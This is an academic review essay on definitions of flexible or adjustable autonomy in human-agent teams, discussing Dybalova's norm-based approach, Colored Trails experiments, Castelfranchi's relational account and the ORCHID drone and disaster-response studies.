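The agent compares its goal with each prohibition separately and does not add up the penalties. It could therefore go ahead with a plan that breaks ten prohibitions, each slightly less important than its goal, even if the total penalty far outweighed the goal. A more basic problem was that the working version could not detect that a plan broke a prohibition until it was carrying out the plan.

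The working version also could not reproduce the change of mind about the gold. The programmer fixed the priorities in advance, and Dybalova lists priorities that change with the situation as future work. An agent could respond differently when it received a new norm, but a shortage of gold alone would not make it value gold more.

### Group norms and the responsible agent

A coordinator may want a team to do something without caring who does which part. To allow this, Dybalova adds group norms, which apply to several members at once. She builds on a classification by Aldewereld and colleagues that separates who has to act from who is to blame if nobody does. Each can be the individual members, the group as a whole, or a representative, which gives nine combinations.

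Group norms can be difficult to follow because one member's compliance may depend on what others do. When a norm allows at most three people on a bridge, stepping onto it breaks the norm only if three are already there. Someone about to cross needs to know how many people are on the bridge and whether any are leaving. If a fourth person steps on, it is also unclear whether that person alone is at fault, especially if someone else had promised to leave.

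Each group has a "responsible agent", which can be a person or software. It receives the group norm and creates a team plan, which divides the norm into individual norms for the members. If everyone fulfils their part by the deadline, the group has fulfilled the whole norm. A part can also go to a smaller group, which divides it again. The responsible agent also has a policy for dividing the sanction.

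In one example, a family has two days to prepare a surprise birthday breakfast, and the father is the responsible agent. He tells his son to buy flour and milk and his daughter to buy flowers, and they lose their television if they fail. He assigns himself the pancakes, and he gets no beer if he doesn't make them.

A group norm therefore leaves the group free to decide how to reach a goal, but the responsible agent makes most of the decisions. The father can redistribute the jobs if the son has no money, while the son can only do his job or accept the punishment. Dybalova proposes that responsible agents also be subject to norms, to stop them from abusing this power. In her software, a responsible agent that fails to assign the individual tasks receives the whole group's sanction.

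She accepts that the approach would not work well in an open system, because members could leave to avoid a penalty. A local volunteer, for example, could go home. This seriously limits the method's use in human-agent collectives, which Jennings and colleagues describe as open.

### Surrounding a coin

Dybalova first developed group norms for a location-based game in which players hunt an invisible truck with a radioactive load. A coordinator places a virtual coin on the map, and the pursuers have to surround it. She later dropped this game from her plans for testing mixed teams of people and agents because errors in satellite positioning would have confused both.

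In her example, four agents have to surround a coin, and the group will lose 1,000 points if they fail. The policy divides the penalty equally among those who did not take their positions. If P is the group penalty and k is the number of agents that failed, each of those agents loses P/k points:

| Agents that did not take their positions | Points each of them loses |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 |
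| 3 | 333 |
| 4 | 250 |

If all four agents fail to take their positions, each loses 250 points, which an agent might rank at priority 5. But if only one fails, it loses all 1,000 points, which it might rank at priority 1. The obligation is the same in both cases, but the best decision can depend on what the other agents do.

Suppose each agent would have to give up another goal worth 400 points to help surround the coin. If it expects the other three to help, it should help too, because otherwise it would lose 1,000 points. If it expects none of them to help, it should pursue its other goal and lose 250 points. Both outcomes are stable because no agent would gain by switching alone. Splitting the penalty among defaulters is fair in one sense, but it also reduces the penalty for each agent when the others fail too.

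Dybalova describes several ways an agent could deal with this:

- A fully aware agent watches the others and keeps adjusting the priority.
- A rational agent adjusts when it learns that another agent has finished its part or missed a deadline.
- A socially altruistic agent always assumes that it would pay the full penalty, so it puts the group first.
- An optimistic agent assumes that everyone else will fail and that it will pay only a fraction. It is optimistic about its own penalty, though not about the coin.

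The agents she built did not make this adjustment. They always assumed the maximum penalty, partly to avoid confusing the people playing with them about what they intended to do. They would therefore treat surrounding the coin as equally important whether everyone else had given up or was in position. This probably made them dependable teammates, but the experiments did not test one of the most interesting ways context could affect an agent's choice.

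### The first Colored Trails study

For her experiments, Dybalova used Colored Trails, a computer game that researchers developed to study how people and software make decisions. Players cross a board of coloured tiles, and each move uses up a chip of the same colour as the tile they move to. A player without the right chip can ask another player for one. She adapted the game so that four players had to surround a chosen tile, one on each side, and succeeded or failed as a team.

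An ordinary coordinator gave each player a position next to the tile. A "flexible" coordinator could also require or forbid a player to use a particular colour, and could require everyone to accept requests for chips. If blue chips were scarce, for example, the coordinator could bar players who had another route from using blue tiles. Coordinators chose norms from a menu and could not write their own. They were also subject to a norm, with a 300-point penalty for imposing more than one colour rule on a player.

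Study I had 20 participants. They played in pairs, each with two software agents as teammates. Each pair was meant to play eight games of up to five minutes. Either a person or an agent coordinated, with or without the extra powers. After each game, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree).

The teams reached 42.5% of their goals. Dybalova writes that the success rate improved over time, but her figures don't show a clear improvement. The rates for the eight games, in order, were 30%, 50%, 40%, 60%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 50%, averaging 45% for the first four and 40% for the last four. Agents coordinated most of the early games and people coordinated the later ones, so practice may have helped while the change of coordinator made the goals harder to reach.

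Participants thought they understood the rules (an average rating of 1.36) and the goals (1.34), but they were less sure that the team had worked well together (2.03). Coordinators gave an average rating of 1.83 to the statement that they could instruct the team, and flexible coordinators gave 2.25 to the statement that they could ensure the team reached its goal.

Those last two averages are not very reliable. Dybalova averaged the results for each game and then averaged those averages, so a game with few responses counted as much as one with many. When she grouped the games by flexible coordinators alone, the same statements averaged 2.48 and 2.62. The middle of the scale is 2.5, so on that calculation the flexible coordinators slightly disagreed that they could ensure success. One game in which both statements received the worst rating, 4, had a large effect on these results.

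The coordinators often saw no need to use their extra powers. One coordinator assigned positions that seemed realistic given each player's chips, gave away some of their own chips, and skipped the additional norms because they seemed pointless and time was running out. This is a sensible way to coordinate a team, but it made many of the "flexible" games much like the ordinary ones.

Participants rated teamwork slightly better with human coordinators than with software ones (1.86 vs. 2.08, where lower is better) and found the prohibitions more reasonable (1.57 vs. 2.15). However, they had more practice by the time people were coordinating, and some of the earlier games included conflicting norms. One player had to go to a blue square but also stay off blue squares. Dybalova set up this conflict deliberately because it had been useful for programming the agents.

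The software coordinators' one clear advantage was that they assigned positions quickly, while people sometimes forgot a player or gave two players the same position. Even so, participants usually didn't notice whether a person or an agent was coordinating until there was a delay or something went wrong.

### The second study

Dybalova ran a second study designed to give coordinators more reason to use their powers. Five people who had already played the game each joined a team with three agents. Some colours were in short supply, and in some games one or more players held most of the chips. She also removed the rule against moving more than one square at a time, which had caused a lot of stress, and allowed more time to set up the norms.

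An agent coordinated the first three games and the person coordinated the next three, always with the extra powers. The table compares the two studies. Lower ratings are better.

| Measure | Study I | Study II |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 20 | 5 |
| Goals reached | 42.5% | 53.3% |
| Coordinator could instruct the team | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Flexible coordinator could ensure success | 2.25 | 1.67 |
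| Participants understood the rules | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| Penalties seemed fair | 1.88 | 1.73 |
| Team worked well together | 2.03 | 2.10 |

The coordinators felt more in control than in Study I, and Dybalova concludes that they better understood how to use obligations and prohibitions. Their answers to the statement about ensuring success improved from 2.0 to 1.8 and then 1.2 over the three games they coordinated.

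However, the comparison can't show that the extra powers made teams more successful. The participants had played before, had more time, and followed different norms. With five people, one more success changes the rate for a game by 20 percentage points, so the 11-point difference between the studies could easily be due to chance. Most importantly, every team in Study II had a flexible coordinator, so no team faced the same shortages with a coordinator who could only assign positions.

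Study I did include both kinds of coordinator, but it didn't isolate the coordinator's effect either, because the rules also differed. In ordinary games, players were not allowed to refuse requests for chips, while in flexible games the coordinator decided whether they had to accept. Dybalova reports success rates by game in the sequence, not by kind of coordinator, so the results don't show which kind did better.

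The thesis also reports the teamwork ratings in Study II inconsistently. In the text, participants gave teamwork an average rating of 2.33 under software coordinators and 1.90 under human ones, which would mean that they preferred human coordinators. In the tables, the two figures are reversed.

The tables are probably right. The ratings for the first three games, which agents coordinated, were 1.8, 1.4 and 2.5, an average of 1.90, and those for the games that people coordinated were 2.8, 2.6 and 1.6, an average of 2.33. Teams nevertheless reached more of their goals in the games that people coordinated, with success rates of 40%, 60% and 80%, compared with 40%, 60% and 40% for the agents.

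Whichever version is right, the ratings don't directly compare human and software coordinators. When an agent coordinated, the participant was an ordinary team member, but when the participant coordinated, all the other players were software. A low rating in the later games may therefore mean the participant was annoyed with the agents they were trying to direct.

They had reason to be annoyed, because in both studies software faults sometimes made agents stop moving even when the coordinator had set everything up correctly. Some norms also arrived late, and one participant's deadline had passed before they saw the obligation. The system combined six components, several of which other developers had written.

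These faults make the success rates hard to interpret, since a team could fail even if the norms and the coordinator's decisions were good. Participants also couldn't always tell a fault from a choice. One thought the agents had stayed still to avoid a fine for using white tiles. An agent that weighs sanctions could reasonably do that, but Dybalova had programmed these agents to put the shared goal first and attributed every failure to do so to errors.

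### People and agents under the same norms

The most useful finding is that most participants paid little attention to the size of a penalty. They disliked breaking any norm, even when breaking a minor one would have helped the team. They were particularly unhappy when conflicting norms made a penalty unavoidable. One participant, for example, lost half their points because they had to finish on a white tile, although white tiles were prohibited.

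This is a problem for a system that uses the size of a penalty to set how much freedom each member has, because the same penalty could restrict a person much more than a software agent. An agent compares the fine with its goals, so raising the fine from 100 to 500 points can change its decision. A person who treats every prohibition as binding would obey even at 100 points.

People also had trouble keeping track of the norms. They found the ticking clock stressful, and one participant thought a player could follow about four rules at most before becoming overloaded. Software agents can handle many more norms at once. Dybalova suggests giving people explanations along with their goals and using sanctions sparingly. That would mean regulating people and agents differently, although part of her approach's appeal was a shared set of norms.

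The studies provide some evidence that norms can coordinate mixed teams. People and agents received rules from the same system, coordinators could change what their teammates had to do, and some teams reached their goals. The participants understood the rules well enough to play, although they had difficulty in the first few games. In the game, they could see the whole board, while the agents had much less information. Dybalova expects the reverse in a real disaster, where people might find it harder to judge which norms make sense.

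The evidence about flexible autonomy is weaker because nobody measured autonomy. Dybalova relied mainly on ratings and interviews in which coordinators described whether they could direct the team. A coordinator could feel fully in control because the other players had little freedom. She would have needed to look at a player's choices to find out whether that player's autonomy had changed, for example by counting the penalty-free routes to the goal before and after a new prohibition.

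The games also did little to test whether autonomy varied with context. The norm against using blue tiles took effect when the coordinator selected it from the menu, whether blue chips were scarce or plentiful. A good coordinator would base this choice on the board, but then the coordinator's judgement, rather than the definition or the software, determined which features of the context mattered.

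## Whether one scheme can hold the definitions together

A single scheme could include all the definitions of flexible autonomy if they describe different parts of the same thing. If they conflict, at most one of them can be right. Applying every definition to the same change in how a team works helps to show whether they conflict.

### One change, scored under each definition

In an invented case, four drones photograph damaged buildings. At first, a person picks each drone's targets, and the drone chooses its own route. Six times per mission, the person calls a drone off one target and sends it to another. Later, the drones decide on all the targets and routes jointly, as equals, and the person doesn't intervene.

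| Definition | What to look at | Before | After | Autonomy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Share in group decisions | A drone's share in choosing its own route | 1 | 1/4 | Falls |
| Share in group decisions | A drone's share in choosing its own targets | 0 | 1/4 | Rises |
| Transfer of control | Human interventions per mission | 6 | 0 | Rises |
| Delegation | Highest level at which the drones choose | Routes | Targets | Rises |
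| Variation with context | Why the arrangement changed | – | – | No result yet |

By Martin and Barber's measure, each drone has lost autonomy over its route and gained some over its targets. A researcher who counts human interventions would see only a gain. A researcher who looks at levels of abstraction would also see only a gain, because the choice of targets limits the choice of routes.

Applying Dybalova's definition requires knowing what caused the change. If the drones took over because smoke had cut the radio link, their autonomy varied with context. If the person got bored and let them take over, it probably didn't, since she defines context by the environment. Even when the cause is known, the definition only establishes whether the drones' autonomy was flexible, not whether it rose or fell, because she provides no way to measure it.

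### Autonomy as a relation

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's account of autonomy is the best candidate for a scheme that covers all of these results. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation. An agent can be autonomous from other agents, or from the stimuli in its environment, and one doesn't guarantee the other. In the version he developed with Falcone, any claim about autonomy has three parts:

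A(x, y, g)

Here x is the agent whose autonomy is in question, y is the party it may be autonomous from, and g is the goal or action concerned. "The drone is autonomous" is therefore incomplete because it leaves out y and g, just as "the hospital is north" leaves out what the hospital is north of.

*Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) uses the same relation for robots with a human operator. It treats a robot that works alone as a special case, in which the robot and the operator have a relationship but don't use it. The scheme therefore covers the ordinary engineering sense of autonomy without a separate definition.

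In *Again on Agents' Autonomy*, Castelfranchi (2001) described his theory as "rather close" to those of Barber and Henry Hexmoor, and thought this was a good basis for a shared definition. The theories do have a lot in common. Dybalova, for example, describes Hexmoor's work with Braynov as distinguishing between autonomy from the user, from the environment and from other agents, which are three choices of y. But Castelfranchi's theory is about dependence on others for something the agent lacks, while Barber's is about intervention in decisions, so the theories can share the three parts of the relation and still measure different things.

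Castelfranchi's (2011) talk slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, add that an agent can be autonomous from another in one context but not in a different one. This is a problem for defining flexible autonomy as autonomy that varies with context. A robot vacuum cleaner works alone on a flat floor but needs someone to carry it up the stairs, so its autonomy varies with context even if its designer fixed everything about how it makes decisions. By that definition, nearly every machine would have flexible autonomy. To exclude the vacuum cleaner, the definition would have to require a change in the arrangement between the machine and other parties, not just in how well the machine copes.

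### Adding a measure and a source of change

The relation covers autonomy at one moment. To cover flexible autonomy, it needs two additions that are not part of Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula. One is a measure, m, of how autonomous x is. The other is a source, s, which is whoever or whatever starts the change. The change is then:

ΔA = Aₘ(x, y, g) afterwards − Aₘ(x, y, g) before, started by s

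An agent has flexible autonomy if ΔA can be something other than zero while the agent is working.

Mercier and colleagues already record something like the source. Their system, designed for a ground robot that looks for fires around a factory, labels every task, permission or piece of information with who or what produced it, such as the operator who asked the robot to drive somewhere. When a plan breaks down, the system can use the labels to work out whether the operator, the robot, the outside world or a written procedure disrupted it.

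The table applies the extended scheme to the main definitions.

| Definition | Who | From whom | About what | Measure | What starts a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Barber | Any agent | Any other agent or a person | How to pursue one goal | Share of the decision | Agents agree on a new framework |
| van der Vecht | An agent | Anyone who influences it | Its own decisions | Whether it controls the influence | Its own rules |
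| Frasheri | An agent | Another agent that could help | One task | Whether it depends on that help | A need for help, such as a low battery |
| Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe | An agent | Its user or another decider | One decision | Who has the decision, and for how long | The agent's planned strategy |
| Feng and colleagues | A language-model agent | Its user | A set of tasks | The least user involvement it needs | Mostly the developer |
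| Falcone and Castelfranchi | The contractor | The client | A delegated task | How open the task is, and who checks it | Either of them |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | A machine | Its operator | One of four functions | A level from 1 to 10 | Mostly the designer |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | An agent | Whoever sets its policies | Particular actions | Which actions are possible and permitted | New permissions, duties or resources |
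| Jennings and colleagues | Agents in a collective | People | Actions and decisions | Guidance, authority or control | Context |
| Dybalova | Any member, including people | Whoever imposes the norms | A course of action | None given | Context, by way of norms |

The definitions based on context are specific about what starts a change but vague about how to measure it. Most of the others are more specific about the measure, so the two kinds can be compatible. For example, Martin and Barber's adaptive radar agents changed their shares in decisions when communication failed or the ships moved, which made their autonomy flexible under both Martin and Barber's definition and Dybalova's.

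Some authors already combine the two. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), about robots that take apart electric-car batteries, defines "variable autonomy" as a robot's ability to shift decisions and control between people and its own software in response to context, workload, the phase of the mission or the robot's condition. The first part of this definition describes a change in who has control, and the rest lists causes. The idea that context should be the cause is older than research on human-agent collectives. Falcone and Castelfranchi began their 1999 paper on delegation by quoting a definition of adjustable autonomy as changing an agent's level of autonomy "depending on the situation".

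### Disagreements that the scheme settles

In the drone case, naming the parties and goals resolves most of the conflict. Each drone became more autonomous from the person about its targets and less autonomous from the other drones about its route, and these two claims don't contradict each other.

The same goes for the automated check in Anthropic's programming agent, which made the agent more autonomous from its user but less autonomous from the checking software.

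In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) discuss two published experiments, one finding that people trust a robot more when it has more autonomy and the other that they trust it less. Kim and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right, because one study seems to have measured how little people intervened and the other how sophisticated the robot's thinking was. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, an average of the two results wouldn't accurately describe the effect of either kind of autonomy.

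Kim and colleagues also object to treating human and robot involvement as shares of a fixed total, where 90% human involvement means 10% robot involvement. A person driving a robot by remote control is heavily involved, while the robot contributes very little. With a swarm of drones, both the person and the robots may be heavily involved. They therefore put human and robot involvement on separate axes.

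Interventions fell from six to zero because the drones took over the choice of targets from the person. They would also have fallen to zero if the person had simply stopped revising the original list of targets, but then the drones would have had nothing new to decide. The number of interventions alone therefore doesn't show how much the drones decide.

### Choosing a measure

Suppose a person can veto a drone's route but never does. The drone is fully autonomous from the person about its route if autonomy is measured by how often the person intervenes, but not if it is measured by who has authority over the route. The drone, the person and the decision are the same under both measures, so the scheme can record this disagreement but can't resolve it.

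Formal authority and actual practice can differ in real organisations too. Alberts (2017), in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, describes military command by three dimensions: who has the right to make decisions, who interacts with whom, and who has which information. Alberts reports that commanders who don't monitor these dimensions usually believe their organisation is working in the way they chose when it is actually working in another. His evidence comes from case studies and anecdotes. Still, it suggests that a measure based on formal authority could miss changes in who actually decides, and that one based on recorded interventions could miss authority that nobody has used yet.

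Castelfranchi and Falcone don't rely on a single measure. According to Dybalova's summary, they distinguish independence, which means needing no help or resources from others, from the autonomy an agent has while working for someone else. In the abstract of *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004), they add that acting within a group limits an agent's autonomy but may also increase it by giving the agent powers and resources.

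Suppose the drones once depended on the person for news of blocked streets but no longer do, because they now pool their maps. Each drone has become more autonomous from the person about its route if autonomy is measured by dependence, but not if it is measured by shares in the decision, because the person has never had a say in the route. An engineer told to make the drones more autonomous from the person would need to know which measure was meant, because better maps would help on the first, while autonomy on the second is already at its maximum.

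### Adding up goals and members

Even with an agreed measure, an overall score depends on how much each goal counts. Take a drone's share in decisions, and let w be the importance of its route and 1 − w the importance of its targets. Its overall autonomy is:

before: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w

after: w × 1/4 + (1 − w) × 1/4 = 1/4

The drone gains autonomy overall only if its route counts for less than a quarter of the total. If route and target count equally, its autonomy falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

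The team's score, however, rises. At first, the four drones together make all the decisions about routes and none about targets, so with equal weights the team scores 1/2. Later they make all the decisions about both, so the team scores 1. By the same measure and with the same weights, every drone has lost autonomy while the team has gained it. Both results can hold because each drone lost most of its say to the other drones, while the team took over the decisions about targets from the person. Adding up the members' scores therefore won't give the autonomy of the group.

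Mercier and colleagues make a related criticism of ALFUS, which rates the autonomy of unmanned vehicles by mission complexity, environmental difficulty and the vehicle's interaction with people. ALFUS combines many different kinds of measurement, and somebody has to decide how much each task counts. Mercier and colleagues find the resulting number hard to interpret. For the drones, a score for each goal and each pair of parties would be more informative than a total, but harder to use in a contract or a safety rule.

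### The case for an absolute notion

Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno reject the starting point of the relational account. In their view, autonomy is absolute and consists in generating one's own goals. They set this out with a colleague in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* (Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, 2003), which describes a hierarchy of things in the world. An object has attributes and abilities. An agent is an object that also has goals, and an autonomous agent has motivations as well:

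agent: goals ≠ ∅

autonomous agent: goals ≠ ∅ and motivations ≠ ∅

Their use of "agent" is much broader than usual. A cup becomes an agent when someone uses it to hold tea, because it then serves that person's goal. Goals come from motivations. Greed, for example, doesn't specify any state of affairs to bring about, but it may lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

They argue that some agents must generate their own goals, because if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. They also argue that an agent can depend on others and still be autonomous. A researcher who can't finish a paper alone has to persuade a colleague to help, but the researcher still chose to write it and the colleague can still refuse. If autonomy were the same as independence, both people would lose some of it whenever they worked together.

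On this view, the change didn't affect the drones' autonomy. If they have no motivations, they weren't autonomous before or after it, because they choose targets only to serve someone else's mission. If their designer had given them motivations such as curiosity, they would be autonomous in both arrangements, and might have accepted the person's targets at first because doing so suited them. "Flexible autonomy" would then be a misleading name for flexible independence.

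The scheme can include a row for this view, with "having goals at all" as the subject and yes or no as the measure. But the "from whom" column would be empty, and the change would always be zero. Luck and d'Inverno could fairly reply that listing their view this way does not mean accepting it.

The argument about where goals start is sound, but it doesn't establish that "autonomy" is the right word for generating goals. The absolute notion of autonomy is also less removed from outside control than it first appears. Luck and colleagues say that nobody can control autonomy externally, by definition, but then suggest that designers could guide agents by giving them suitable motivations, and choosing an agent's motivations gives a designer a good deal of control over it.

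Luck and colleagues don't insist strongly on the view in practice. They set aside the possibility that generating goals comes in degrees. They accept independence as a useful approximation that people can measure and adjust, and warn that autonomy in their strong sense could be very dangerous in weapons. They also expected the two views to converge.

The views already overlap in one respect, because Castelfranchi treats having one's own goals as the most demanding case of the relation, the "complete/deep/true form" of autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) draws on philosophy to support the stronger notion. He finds it odd that engineers use "autonomy" for working towards a fixed goal without human guidance, when philosophers generally use it for the capacity to give oneself the law. Kim and colleagues found both ideas in writing about human autonomy, where some authors emphasise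 self-determination and others independence.

The relational account is more useful for flexible autonomy because it can describe a change in how autonomous a system is. The absolute view is still a reason to be careful with large claims, since the drones gained some influence over their targets but nothing close to purposes of their own.

### Reviews and official vocabularies

Reviews of the research have not produced a shared definition. Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha (2019) reviewed 171 papers on adjustable autonomy, 78 of them in detail. They describe adjustable autonomy as letting a system operate in different conditions of autonomy and transferring control between its operators, which is close to the transfer-of-control definition. Hauptman and colleagues reviewed work on adaptive autonomy and ended with their own definition. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro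 and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, covers similar topics under the name "adaptive automation".

Kim and colleagues counted how 500 papers on human-robot interaction used the word autonomy and its relatives:

| How the paper used the term | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Defined robot autonomy explicitly | 98 |
| Implied a definition | 137 |
| Used it only as a label, as in "autonomous robot" | 238 |
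| Mentioned robot autonomy only when describing other work | 16 |
| Referred only to human autonomy | 11 |

About a fifth of the papers gave an explicit definition. Of the 235 that stated or implied one, 178 treated autonomy as a robot operating without human involvement, and three treated it as how far the robot itself pursues goals. Some papers fitted more than one category. One researcher sorted most of the papers alone, so the smaller categories are probably less reliable than the overall pattern. Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the single scale with six forms of autonomy.

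*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (2026), a systematic review, still arranges robots on a single scale from teleoperation through semi-autonomy to full autonomy. Its teleoperation category includes systems in which a language model writes what the robot will say and an experimenter approves it. On Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, such a robot would be at level 5, halfway to full automation, at least for speech.

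The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) also defines autonomy mainly by independence, as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators. The word "particularly" allows external guidance to include guidance from other machines.

Standards bodies have tried to standardize the vocabulary for particular industries. In June 2024, BSI, the British national standards body, published a preview of the second version of its Flex 1903 vocabulary for new kinds of aviation. BSI (2024) defines autonomy as a characteristic of a system, represented by a scale of human oversight and control. It distinguishes this from an "autonomous operation", in which the human is out of the loop. By this definition, the four drones gained autonomy when the person stopped intervening,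 and their loss of control to one another doesn't count as a loss of autonomy.

The National Academies' 2022 glossary defines flexible autonomy itself in terms of a changing level of automation. A committee chaired by Mica Endsley, whose experiments on levels of automation informed much of the field, wrote the glossary for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Another entry defines the level as the amount of control or authority that people grant the automation for a given task. By that definition, the drones' level of automation for choosing targets rose, whether or not their abilities changed.

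However, the glossary defines an autonomous system by its ability to respond to situations that its designers neither programmed nor anticipated. A machine that lacks this ability could therefore have flexible autonomy without having autonomy, as long as people varied how much authority they gave it.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many researchers use the term "flexible autonomy", or how many have adopted the Academies' definition. The reviews are about "adjustable autonomy", "adaptive autonomy" and "adaptive automation", which suggests that those terms are more established. Searching only for "flexible autonomy" will probably miss much of the relevant research.

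## Whether a context-dependent definition is adequate for human-agent collectives

Defining flexible autonomy as autonomy that varies with context includes no measure of autonomy, so the definition couldn't be used to tell whether the four drones had gained or lost it. But leaving the measure open has some advantages for a human-agent collective. In the short-lived teams that Jennings and colleagues describe, members may drop out when they are exhausted or run out of power, and central control is impossible if the collective is large and keeps changing. A definition that assumed one user for each agent, or a fixed list of decision-makers, might stop fitting such a group within hours.

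Software in a collective may also give people instructions, but many definitions cover only how far people intervene in a machine's work. Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues' *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response* describes a planning agent that assigns tasks to human rescue teams. The teams may reject its plans because the software can't account for all their preferences or everything in the real world. A count of human interventions would include these rejections but not the freedom people lose when they take orders from the agent.

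A single measure can also miss part of a change. Suppose three drones have divided three buildings among themselves, and a commander then sends the first drone to the second drone's building. The other two drones have to divide the remaining two buildings between them. The commander redirected only one drone, but all three now have fewer buildings to choose from.

The context-based definition covers all of these cases, but it is less clear whether the definition is precise enough to be useful. Two experiments from ORCHID, the project that developed the idea, give some evidence on this.

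### The drone experiment

In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues take flexible autonomy to mean that control can shift between a team of people and a team of agents during the work. They tested software that helps two people direct six simulated drones. The 40 participants worked in pairs, with one person planning the flights and the other watching the camera feeds for 20 hidden targets. Each run lasted up to ten minutes.

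The planner assigned every drone by hand in half of the runs, and an algorithm called max-sum proposed the assignments in the other half. With max-sum, the drones and a base station exchanged messages about the value of each possible assignment, and each drone took the best one. The planner could overrule the algorithm by fixing a drone to a task, and max-sum then reassigned the other drones to fit.

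Three of the six drones also dropped out, one at a time, in half of the runs. Every pair worked under all four combinations.

| Average per run | By hand, no drop-outs | With max-sum, no drop-outs | By hand, with drop-outs | With max-sum, with drop-outs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assignments the planner made by hand | 27.4 | 5.7 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Planner's workload score | 28.9 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 29.9 |

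The software saved effort. When drones dropped out, planners clicked an average of 32 fewer times with max-sum than without it. But pairs found about as many targets with or without it, and finding targets was the aim of the exercise. When drones dropped out, pairs completed an average of 5.9 tasks using max-sum and 2.6 by hand, but the results with max-sum varied widely. The difference was statistically significant only for tasks that sent a drone to a single point.

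The workload scores from a standard questionnaire are the best evidence that autonomy should depend on context. Max-sum made the planner's job feel harder when nothing went wrong and slightly easier when drones failed. One participant explained part of the extra work: "I would watch the next allocation from the corner of my eye".

However, each pair always did the run without drop-outs before the matching run with drop-outs, and performance got worse over time, probably because participants were getting tired. The change in workload might therefore be due to tiredness rather than the lost drones. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that they would have needed 80 participants to test both orders.

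### The AtomicORCHID field game

*Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, by Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, describes an outdoor game called AtomicORCHID in which software directed people, the reverse of the drone experiment. Eight players with smartphones had 30 minutes to rescue 16 virtual targets before a simulated radioactive cloud covered the area. Each rescue needed two players with particular roles, such as a medic and a firefighter. Players could see the radiation level only where they stood, while a member of the research team at headquarters could see the whole cloud.

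In one session, headquarters assigned the tasks by text message. In two others, a planning agent assigned them, players could accept or reject each assignment with a tap, and headquarters could overrule the agent. Each session had different players, 24 in all.

| Result | Headquarters assigned tasks | Agent assigned tasks, first session | Agent assigned tasks, second session |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
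| Targets rescued | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Players' average health at the end | 40 | 91 | 72 |

These results favour the agent, but three sessions are too few to show that it caused the improvement, especially with a different person at headquarters each time. Ramchurn and colleagues wanted to see how people would deal with an agent that told them what to do, and did not aim for statistical significance.

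Players accepted 24 of the agent's 52 assignments, rejected 11, and either didn't respond to the other 17 or couldn't agree about them. Every rejected assignment would have split up an existing team or paired the player with someone further away. The suggested partner was on average 86 metres away in rejected assignments and 12 metres in accepted ones. In nine of the 11 cases, one rejection was enough to get a plan that kept the team together. Jennings and colleagues had expected this kind of tension between software that keeps re-forming teams and people who prefer stable ones.

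The person at headquarters overruled the agent five times but mostly stopped assigning tasks and warned players about the cloud instead. The agent therefore mostly controlled who did what, though players could refuse and headquarters could overrule the agent. In the session without the agent, headquarters formally had full authority, but players discussed only 15 of its 43 assignments, and only two led to a rescue.

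### Whether almost any machine would qualify

The context-dependent definition seems to include a robot vacuum cleaner that can't climb stairs. It may also include a street lamp that switches on at dusk, or any other machine that follows a conditional rule.

Dybalova's definition partly avoids this problem because it concerns the freedom to select a course of action. The lamp can do only one thing at noon and one thing at dusk, so its behaviour changes but it has no freedom at either time. A drone that may choose among five routes in calm weather and two in high wind has some freedom in both conditions, and more of it in calm weather.

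But this doesn't exclude enough, because an engineer could have written the wind rule years earlier for a drone that always works alone. As with the vacuum cleaner, the remedy is to require a change in the arrangement between members. The rule "In high wind, ask the operator before flying near tall buildings" would then count, because it gives the operator a say they didn't have before, while "In high wind, avoid tall buildings" would not.

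ORCHID's own use of the term gives little help in deciding what counts as flexible autonomy. The publication list in the Orchid Project's *Flexible Autonomy* gives "flexible autonomy" as a keyword for work on drones, household energy tariffs, the readability of terms and conditions, and films that use measurements of the viewer's body. The project probably used the keyword for everything in one of its research areas, so the list isn't strong evidence of what its members thought the term meant. The objection is right about the definition's wording, which is simple to fix.

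### Tired people and uncertain agents

Dybalova's phrase "features of the environment" leaves it unclear whether context includes a member's own condition, such as a responder's tiredness or the uncertainty in a drone's identification of a casualty.

One way to deal with this is to define the environment more widely. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz give a mathematical account of autonomy that includes the state of a robot's sensors, moving parts and computer in the state of its environment. The drone's lack of confidence would then be a feature of the environment. A definition could treat a person's tiredness the same way, although it would be clearer to add "or of its members" after "features of the environment".

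Detecting these conditions is harder than including them in a definition. *HAC-ER* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2015) describes a disaster-response system whose planning agent doesn't account for who is tired or who prefers to work together. The system therefore lets responders reject tasks and commanders edit the plan, so a tired responder can get an easier job without anyone measuring tiredness. ORCHID also planned to use brain scans to record the mental activity of people controlling drones, but the scans would not reveal everything that matters, such as which tasks people want to put first. Participants in the drone experiment complained that max-sum lacked this information.

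Members can also be wrong about the context, and widening the definition doesn't solve this problem. In AtomicORCHID, the agent calculated that the cloud would cover one target before any player could reach it. Headquarters sent players anyway, and they rescued the target because they could run faster than the agent had estimated.

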